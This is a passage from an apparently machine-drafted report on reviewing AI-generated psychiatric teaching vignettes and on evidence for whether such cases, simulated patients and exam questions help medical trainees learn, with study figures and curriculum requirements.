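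Supervision depends on the teacher noticing the fault. If the teacher works from an explanation that contains an outdated criterion, the class will learn that criterion. Students are an unreliable backup, since even after training, medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy in a study by Waldock and colleagues, which *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites. WVU Today reported no test of the debriefing, so the case for it rests on the judgement of experienced teachers.

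### Review before a Swiss specialist exam

*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of checking AI-written questions before use. It describes how GPT-4o's questions came to be included in a Swiss national exam for doctors training as specialists in gynaecology and obstetrics. The team refined its prompt until further changes stopped helping, then generated 90 draft questions. Meanwhile, eight specialists wrote new questions at a workshop, where small groups revised them.

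| Stage | GPT-4o's questions | Specialists' new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
| Approved by the board | 23 | 15 |
| Used in the exam | 12 | 14 |

Half of GPT-4o's drafts failed the first screening. The team gave these reasons, sometimes more than one for the same question:

- too little thinking required (27 questions)
- structural flaws, such as clues to the answer or implausible distractors (24)
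- factual errors, clinically irrelevant content or an unclear vignette (12)
- duplication of existing content (7)

Most of the rejected drafts were too simple or badly constructed, and a minority had errors or unclear content. Broad prompts also produced many questions on the same familiar topics. GPT-4o could not produce adequate questions on sexual medicine, and it offered few on emergencies. A psychiatry department that asks for "cases about chatbots" could similarly get many versions of the case about the young man with delusions.

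The board's 15 or so specialists knew that some questions came from an AI, but not which ones. They approved 51% of GPT-4o's questions and 65% of the specialists'. The exam committee then capped the AI questions at 12 because it had never used any before, and it favoured the best ones.

Even these 12 questions were easier than the rest for the 304 candidates who sat the exam. On average, 84.7% answered them correctly, compared with 73.5% for the specialists' new questions and 69.4% for older questions from the exam's question bank. Discrimination was similar, averaging 0.24 for GPT-4o's questions and 0.19 for the specialists' new ones among less experienced candidates, and 0.15 for both among more experienced candidates.

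GPT-4o's distractors, or wrong options, were weaker. Eleven of its 12 questions had a single best answer, and in six of those, no distractor attracted as many as 5% of the more experienced candidates. This also happened in two of the 11 comparable new questions by specialists and five of the 56 older ones. The difference between six and two could easily be due to chance. The older questions are a demanding comparison because they had been used in earlier exams and the organisers had revised any that performed badly.

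The review removed many bad questions but did not make the rest as hard as the specialists' questions. Anschuetz and colleagues acknowledge that it may even have made the AI questions easier on average, if the reviewers tended to reject the complex or ambiguous ones. The team did not record every edit, so it can't separate the effect of the reviewers' choices from the model's tendencies. A psychiatry department should look at the answers after the first class has taken a question and replace any distractor that nobody chose.

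The share of AI-generated material that reviewers reject varies with the subject and the standard they apply. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, faculty discarded 25% of 260 AI-generated questions, edited 33% and kept 42% unchanged. They kept 60% unchanged in molecular pathology, but discarded 42% in clinical microbiology.

### When the reviewers disagree

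The nearest example from psychiatry is a test of how well GPT-4 models triage mental health emergencies in young people. Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, had ChatGPT draft 22 vignettes about psychosis, suicidal thoughts, substance abuse, extreme anxiety and violent behaviour. Four members of the team reviewed and refined the vignettes, and dropped one because they disagreed significantly about its content and presentation.

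That was reasonable for a study comparing the models' decisions with clinicians', and it would be reasonable for an exam, where each question needs one right answer. A class discussion doesn't need one. If the reviewers disagree because the case is badly written, it needs rewriting, but if they disagree because the patient is hard to place, the case may be one of the best in the set, provided the teacher tells the students that experts differed.

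A rule of dropping every disputed case would also leave mostly obvious emergencies and obvious routine cases. In the triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians disagreed most about the middle levels of urgency, so the rule would remove many patients like Ruth.

### Why reviewers may miss a fault

Review works only if the reviewers don't defer to the text. A well-written case with a confidently worded explanation might well encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

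Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested this on 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and rated their trust in it. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong on purpose. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. (The second figure falls to 13% without the 50 decisions that participants failed to record in time, which the researchers had counted as rejections.)

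The participants accepted far more of the correct advice than of the wrong advice, so they were not simply guessing. They also trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But they often accepted it anyway, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. A reviewer might likewise doubt a vignette and still approve it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about psychiatrists, because most of the participants were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses alone, and nobody verified their qualifications. But wrong suggestions can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could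 consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Doctors offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those offered error-free suggestions.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes this bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

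Supporting material can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. But when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, they resisted it only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such a citation. The WVU vignettes came with explanations of the answers, which could affect a reviewer similarly.

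The danger may be smaller for teaching cases than these experiments suggest. The participants were trying to solve a case and the AI offered help, whereas a reviewer is looking for faults and usually has more time. The Swiss team rejected half of the drafts it screened, and the WVU psychiatrists raised safety concerns about cases they otherwise liked. Neither group seems to have been overly impressed by the prose, but it is not known how many faults they missed.

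Omissions are the errors most likely to get past a human reviewer. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page, whereas the fault in Ruth's first vignette is a missing conversation about suicide, and every sentence that is there is fine.

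Careful review also takes time. In *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three teachers independently checked 25 case drafts by DeepSeek-V3 on subjects such as lead poisoning. Every draft needed correction. On average, each teacher spent 19 minutes on a case and found 1.7 wrong medical values or thresholds and 2.4 logical inconsistencies. At that rate, three psychiatrists would need a total of about 28 hours to review 30 cases. A busy department might settle for one reviewer and a quick read, which would give much less protection than the word "supervision" suggests.

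### Ways to make review more reliable

A checklist can help with omissions, since it makes the reviewer look for something that may not be there. *When Assessment Theory Meets Generative AI* recommends checking clinical accuracy, the kind of thinking a question demands, and common flaws in its construction. Su and colleagues' categories of error could serve the same purpose. For a psychiatric case about a chatbot user, the reviewer might answer these questions in writing (the list is invented):

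1. What diagnosis would I give before looking at the marked answer?
2. Which fact in the case rules out each wrong option?
3. Where does the case deal with suicide, danger to others and self-neglect? If it doesn't, is the gap deliberate?
4. Do the facts support the recommended level of care?
5. Does the chat log justify the role that the explanation gives to the chatbot?

Written answers are more useful than ticked boxes because a reviewer who has to quote the case's sentence on suicide will notice if there isn't one, or if it is only "She denies suicidal thoughts."

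The Swiss board's blinded review guards against bias for or against an AI author, but it doesn't make omissions easier to see. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* advises examining AI questions more closely than human ones, which reviewers can't do if they don't know which are which. The Swiss team's sequence can get around this problem, because people who knew the source screened the AI drafts before the blinded board judged the remaining drafts alongside the specialists' questions.

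Other models could also point reviewers to doubtful passages. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them containing deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which one helped. With teaching cases, all the models might also overlook the same omission, and a green light might make the reviewer less careful.

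### Thinking first, then looking at the AI's answer

The first question on the checklist applies to students as well. Muhammad, Sharp and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training*, propose that residents make their own assessment before they see any AI output. First-year residents would interview the patient, examine the mental state and list the possible diagnoses unaided. Second-year residents would practise criticising AI output under supervision. In the third year, residents would begin using AI clinically, still with a supervisor, and by the fourth year they would audit AI use and supervise their juniors. Residents would move on when they had shown they were ready, whatever their year.

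Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026) propose in *Generative AI in psychiatric education* that learners justify including or excluding each diagnosis an AI suggests. They add that individual vigilance is not enough, and propose four levels of oversight: discussion with a supervisor, reviews of learners' chat logs, audits of whole year groups, and a procedure for stopping harmful recommendations.

Both proposals mainly concern trainees who use AI themselves, whereas students given a WVU vignette read a case their teacher generated. The principle is still easy to transfer. A teacher could hand out Ruth's case without the options or the explanation and have each student write down a diagnosis, the risks and a plan before seeing the parts GPT-5 Pro wrote that were held back. Students who overlooked the risk of suicide would see the omission in their own answers, and those who considered it would have grounds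 to criticise the model's explanation.

There is little evidence for this order. Muhammad and colleagues found few studies of how AI curricula affect psychiatric trainees. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first or the second opinion. That result gives no clear reason to insist on one order to improve accuracy. In training, though, teachers also want to know what students can do without help, and they can't find out if the students have already read the answer.

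### Could better models need less review?

A psychiatrist who had helped design the triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues screened GPT-5.4's 112 vignettes for it and rejected none. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rejection rate would be about 2.7%, but only if the cases are independent and the reviewer missed nothing.

Reviewers can also make no corrections because their checks are lenient. Choudhury and colleagues used GPT-4, a much older model, to draft their 42 cases, and neither they nor the physician who reviewed the cases corrected any reference diagnoses. Su and colleagues' reviewers also checked thresholds, consistency and wording, and they corrected every draft they saw. The cases from the two projects may differ in quality, but the reviewers also looked for different things.

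A department that wanted to review less would therefore need to measure its reviewers as well as the model. One way is to plant faults. Suppose a colleague secretly removes the risk assessment from 20 cases in a large set, and the reviewers notice 15 of the 20. They catch about 75% of such omissions. If they also find six that nobody planted, the set probably had about eight to begin with, and two are still in it. (The numbers are invented, and the estimate assumes that planted omissions are as easy to spot as real ones.)

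The department could then compare the model's fault rate with that of human authors on the same topics, using reviewers who don't know who wrote each case. If the model did at least as well over several hundred varied cases, including patients at moderate risk, one reviewer might be enough instead of three, and for simple cases it might be enough to check a random sample. The department would need to repeat the test for each new model, since OpenAI's own results on self-harm conversations got worse between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also do well to keep planting faults, because reviewers who rarely find real ones may stop looking carefully.

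None of this would remove the need for a teacher in the classroom. Even if a better model could describe Ruth's risk flawlessly, a student might read the description, agree with it, and still forget to ask the next patient about risk.

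## Whether such cases help trainees learn

Researchers have to test students to find out whether a case like Ruth's changes what students do with their next patient. The WVU psychiatrists judged that the cases held enough information to benefit students, but students may not learn from it. Some will already know it, and others will skim past the sentence that matters. An experienced psychiatrist may misjudge whether students will learn from a case, because the important sentence is obvious to an expert.

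### From satisfaction to patient care

Studies of teaching can measure four main kinds of outcome. With Ruth's case, they might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Outcome | What researchers would look for |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Students say that the case was realistic and taught them something |
| Knowledge | In a later test, they can say which facts would make Ruth's risk higher |
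| Observed skill | With an actor playing a new patient, they ask about suicide and chatbots without a reminder |
| Care of patients | On the ward, more depressed patients get a proper risk assessment |

Each outcome is closer to what patients need than the one above it, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. A student can list every risk factor for suicide on a test and still be too embarrassed to raise the subject with a patient.

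Confidence belongs in the first row because researchers usually measure it by asking students how confident they feel. A gain in confidence alone could do harm if it made a resident less likely to call a supervisor.

The last row is the hardest to study. A resident attends lectures, sees other patients and gets advice from senior doctors between reading a case and treating a similar patient, so any improvement is difficult to credit to one case.

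*AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024* (Weightman, Chur-Hansen and Clark, 2025) found very little evidence on whether AI-written psychiatric cases help trainees learn. The review covered 26 publications and documents, half of them opinion pieces. Several authors described using AI to write vignettes or other teaching material, but few had evaluated the results.

### A GPT-5 case and a clinicians' case in Greece

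A cardiology trial comes close to the comparison that the WVU study lacked. In *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios*, Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 131 fifth-year medical students in Thessaloniki to one of two virtual patients, which are interactive computer simulations of patients. The students used their phones to treat the simulated patient for a heart attack, making 16 decisions and getting feedback on each.

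A team of five, including a professor of cardiology and a professor of emergency medicine, wrote one case. GPT-5 wrote the other, in its standard and thinking modes but not the Pro setting that WVU used. The same two professors reviewed GPT-5's case twice. They were not allowed to rewrite it by hand, so they had GPT-5 correct it through further prompts. The students didn't know that an AI had written one of the cases. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, with these average results:

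| Students' rating (1 to 5) | GPT-5 case (67 students) | Clinicians' case (64 students) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism and validity | 4.11 | 3.81 | .003 |
| Mental effort (lower means less demanding) | 3.03 | 3.67 | <.001 |
| Self-reported learning and reflection | 3.86 | 3.64 | .05 |
| Engagement and satisfaction | 4.28 | 4.16 | .31 |

The difference in realism is clear but modest. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the GPT-5 case would give the higher realism score about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For self-reported learning, the figure is about 60%. The learning result is weak evidence of a difference because it is borderline and the researchers did not correct for making four comparisons.

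All four ratings belong in the first row of the outcomes table. The students said how much they had learned, but nobody tested them.

It is also unclear whether a less demanding case is a better one. GPT-5's case may have been better organised, which would leave students more attention for the medicine, or it may have been easier. The clinicians' case included electrocardiograms, angiograms and heart ultrasound, while GPT-5's relied more on ordinary images and a chest X-ray. Students who had to interpret more test results would report more effort.

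The realism scores should be read with similar caution, since fifth-year students have treated few heart attacks. Bantidos and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's wording may have seemed realistic because it resembled the students' textbooks. That resemblance would not be a strength in psychiatry, where many of the clinicians who commented on GPT-3.5's cases in the Quebec study found them stereotyped.

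The trial's main problem is that it had only one case from each source, and a larger class would not solve that. The 131 students give a fairly good idea of how these two cases compare, but another case by GPT-5 or by the same clinicians might have done worse.

The researchers estimated that GPT-5's case took half a day to develop and the clinicians' case a weekend day and two afternoons. They made these rough estimates afterwards, without a log, and counted calendar time, not hours of work per person. The clinicians also had to find medical images. The professors who reviewed GPT-5's case had already helped write one on the same subject, which probably made their review quicker.

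A similar trial tested vignettes with exam questions, the format used at WVU. Bantidos and colleagues report that Coşkun and colleagues gave 74 medical students vignettes written by ChatGPT or by people, and the students' ratings did not differ significantly on any of ten statements. But only six of ChatGPT's 15 multiple-choice questions separated stronger from weaker students acceptably well, so the students' approval of the vignettes did not show that the questions worked.

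### Virtual patients in psychiatry

Psychiatry has more evidence on virtual patients than on written cases. In *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training*, Kilincel, Bulut and colleagues (2026) combined ten studies with about 450 participants, including medical students, psychiatry residents and nursing students. They concluded that training with these virtual patients improves interviewing, knowledge and confidence.

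The ten studies are weak support for AI-written cases, because only two of them clearly used a language model. Most of the studies from before 2018 used pre-programmed patients, whose answers follow a branching script. These studies can show that practising on a simulated patient is useful, but not that a language model writes or plays one well.

The pooling is also doubtful. Kilincel and colleagues' pooled result for confidence combines a confidence questionnaire, a coding of how empathetically clinicians spoke, and a thematic analysis of interviews with 15 nursing students. These measure different things, and a thematic analysis has no score to average. The text describes the combined effects in terms such as "moderate" without giving their size.

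The individual studies are more informative, and they cover three of the four outcomes:

- **Confidence:** 32 psychiatry residents in Sweden felt more confident after treating a virtual refugee with trauma.
- **Knowledge:** Residents in Sweden raised their average score on a test about post-traumatic stress disorder from 7.44 to 8.47. In an American pilot study, 15 trainees interviewed a virtual adolescent with the same disorder, and their knowledge hardly changed.
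- **Observed skill:** In a randomised trial, 64 clinicians spoke with a virtual suicidal patient, and those who had shown little empathy at the start improved. In Japan, medical students who practised with a GPT-based patient scored 28.1 in an interview exam, compared with 27.1 for earlier students who had not.

The Swedish studies had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the same kind of test twice. The Japanese students may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways, and one point is a small gain. An experiment by Sanz and colleagues is more relevant. In it, 60 psychology trainees either interviewed a psychiatric patient played by ChatGPT or were in a control group. The ChatGPT group improved more in a scored interview, though Kilincel and colleagues give no figures. None of the ten studies measured the care of real patients.

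A newer pilot is closer in subject to the WVU cases. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Simulated Virtual Patient Platform*, Hassoulas, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 20 medical students at Cardiff take a history from an AI patient with acute psychosis and assess the risk. The students' confidence in both tasks rose significantly, and all of them thought the platform was a useful addition to their course. The study had no control group and did not measure whether the students got better at either task. When the school made the simulation part of a second-year unit, 74% of 93 respondents found it useful for practising on their own. This figure may be a better guide to how an ordinary class would respond, since the first 20 students had completed every part of a study and were probably keener than most.

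### A simulated consultation for residents

In *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues (2026) built a practice version of the assessed consultation that psychiatry residents in Canada must pass. One model plays the patient in an interview based on the real 55-minute one. The resident then presents the case to a second model, which marks the performance on the official form and answers questions about its feedback.

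Nine residents and five members of the research team tried the simulated patient. The residents gave it an average of 5.00 out of 5 for showing typical symptoms of depression, but only 2.78 each for ease of building rapport and for conveying emotional distress. The interface partly explains the low scores, because four of the nine residents typed their questions without realising that they could speak, and the lowest scores came from this group. But even when the patient speaks, it has no face or posture, and psychiatrists learn a lot from both. One resident chose a patient with schizophrenia, and the model could not reproduce all of that patient's behaviour in conversation.

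The marks were more reliable for whole sections than for single items. The two psychiatrists who checked the residents' sessions agreed very little with each other on individual items (ICC 0.19) and not much more with the model (0.25 and 0.49). All three agreed well on section totals (0.89 to 0.93). A resident could therefore reasonably act on a low mark for a whole section, but would have little reason to worry about a low mark on a single item.

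Rueda and colleagues were testing whether the system worked, so they did not measure learning. Their results suggest that a simulated patient is currently better for practising which questions to ask than for learning how to win a patient's trust.

### A trial that measured skill

In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial that measured observed skill, the third kind of outcome. The trial covered general communication with patients, not psychiatry. Fifty students at a British medical school took their usual course, and 22 of them, chosen by coin toss, also had access to SimPatient, a chatbot that plays patients. The researchers asked these 22 students to complete at least ten practice sessions, each lasting 20 minutes or more.

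The title describes a one-year trial because trained examiners scored the students' communication in two exams a year apart. The SimPatient group had access to SimPatient for only the last three months. Relative to the pass mark, that group gained 10.96 points and the other students gained 6.11. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the extra gain at 4.4 points (95% confidence interval −13.6 to 22.4, P = .63). SimPatient might therefore have helped a great deal, made no difference, or made the students worse at communicating.

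The trial was too small to settle the question. Changes in students' scores between exams had a standard deviation of about 32 points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 160 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of ten points. A single psychiatry residency has far fewer residents than that, so testing the WVU cases would require several programmes or a more precise measure.

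The SimPatient users were fairly satisfied, with an average rating of 7.6 out of 10. The questionnaire alone would have made the simulator look like a success.

Wang and colleagues describe other trials with clearer results, which may depend on what the AI was compared with. In a trial by Wang, Fan and colleagues with 56 students, those who practised on GPT-simulated patients scored 86.79 in a clinical exam, compared with 73.64 for those who used conventional role play. Tyrrell and colleagues compared AI patients with human actors in 378 students. Both groups reported better skills, but the AI group reported slightly less improvement. An AI patient may be a good substitute for ordinary role play but a poorer one for a trained actor. SimPatient did not replace any other training, so even a clear benefit might have come from the extra hours of practice.

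### Reading about a patient and interviewing one

These results don't transfer directly to the WVU cases, because reading a vignette exercises different skills from interviewing a simulated patient. Daniel's vignette gives the student the facts, and the student has to decide what they mean. In an interview, the student would first have to think to ask about voices and chatbots, and phrase the questions so that a suspicious man would answer them.

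The prompt for SimPatient instructed the model to be "reluctant to volunteer information." If Daniel were simulated this way, a student could finish the interview without hearing about the chatbot, even if the same student did very well on the written case. The teacher would see the omission in the transcript.

Vignettes have their own advantages. They take minutes, and everyone in the class has the same facts to discuss. They can also show extracts from several weeks of chat, which would be hard to fit into one interview. A psychiatrist can check a vignette before any student sees it. A simulated patient generates its replies during the conversation, so a teacher can test the system in advance but can't review the replies a particular student will get.

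The interview and the written vignette would probably work well together. Residents could first interview Daniel, played by an actor or a model, and write down a diagnosis and a plan. They would then read the vignette with the chat log and see what they had failed to ask. The debriefing could cover both the missed questions and the diagnosis. To measure whether the residents had learned anything, the teacher could have them interview a different patient a month later and count how many asked about chatbot use and suicide.

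### The cases in a residency curriculum

Zheng linked the cases to an ACGME goal of AI competency, but the requirements that apply to every specialty contain no such goal. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), in force since July, sets out what residents must be able to do in six areas of competency, and AI appears in none of them. Zheng may have been referring to another document, since ACGME also has requirements for individual specialties.

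AI may soon enter the common requirements. On 8 September 2026, five weeks after WVU announced its study, ACGME posted a draft for comment, the proposed revision of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026). It would take effect on 1 July 2028, and two of its competency requirements mention AI:

| Area | In force now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | Residents must show a commitment to professionalism and ethical principles | Programmes must teach and assess both, "including in the use of technology (e.g., artificial intelligence)" |
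| Systems-based practice | Residents must understand the wider health system and be able to call on its resources | Programmes must teach and assess this, including the use of "existing and emerging technologies (e.g., artificial intelligence)" |

The draft would explicitly require programmes to teach and assess these things. Its wording is broad, with AI included only as an example of technology, and ACGME could change it after the comments.

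The WVU cases fit this draft only partly. Both passages are mainly about how doctors use technology, but Daniel's case is about how a patient uses it. A resident could learn a lot about delusions from it, but nothing about whether to trust an AI's diagnosis. A teacher could cover both by telling the class that GPT-5 Pro wrote the case and asking them to find weak points in its explanation.

The cases better match the AI competencies that Torous and colleagues proposed for psychiatry, which Weightman and colleagues summarise. Torous and colleagues arranged these competencies under ACGME's six headings, but ACGME did not issue them. They include educating patients about AI tools and explaining the tools' risks and benefits. Residents would practise both if they had to decide what to tell Daniel about his chatbot.

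A programme can use the cases without an AI requirement, because ACGME already counts case discussions and simulations among the teaching activities that residents may attend. Finding time is harder. Psychiatry curricula are full, and Starke and colleagues warn that more AI content could overload them. A department could avoid this by replacing one of its existing psychosis cases with Daniel's, so that residents learn about chatbots in a session they already attend.
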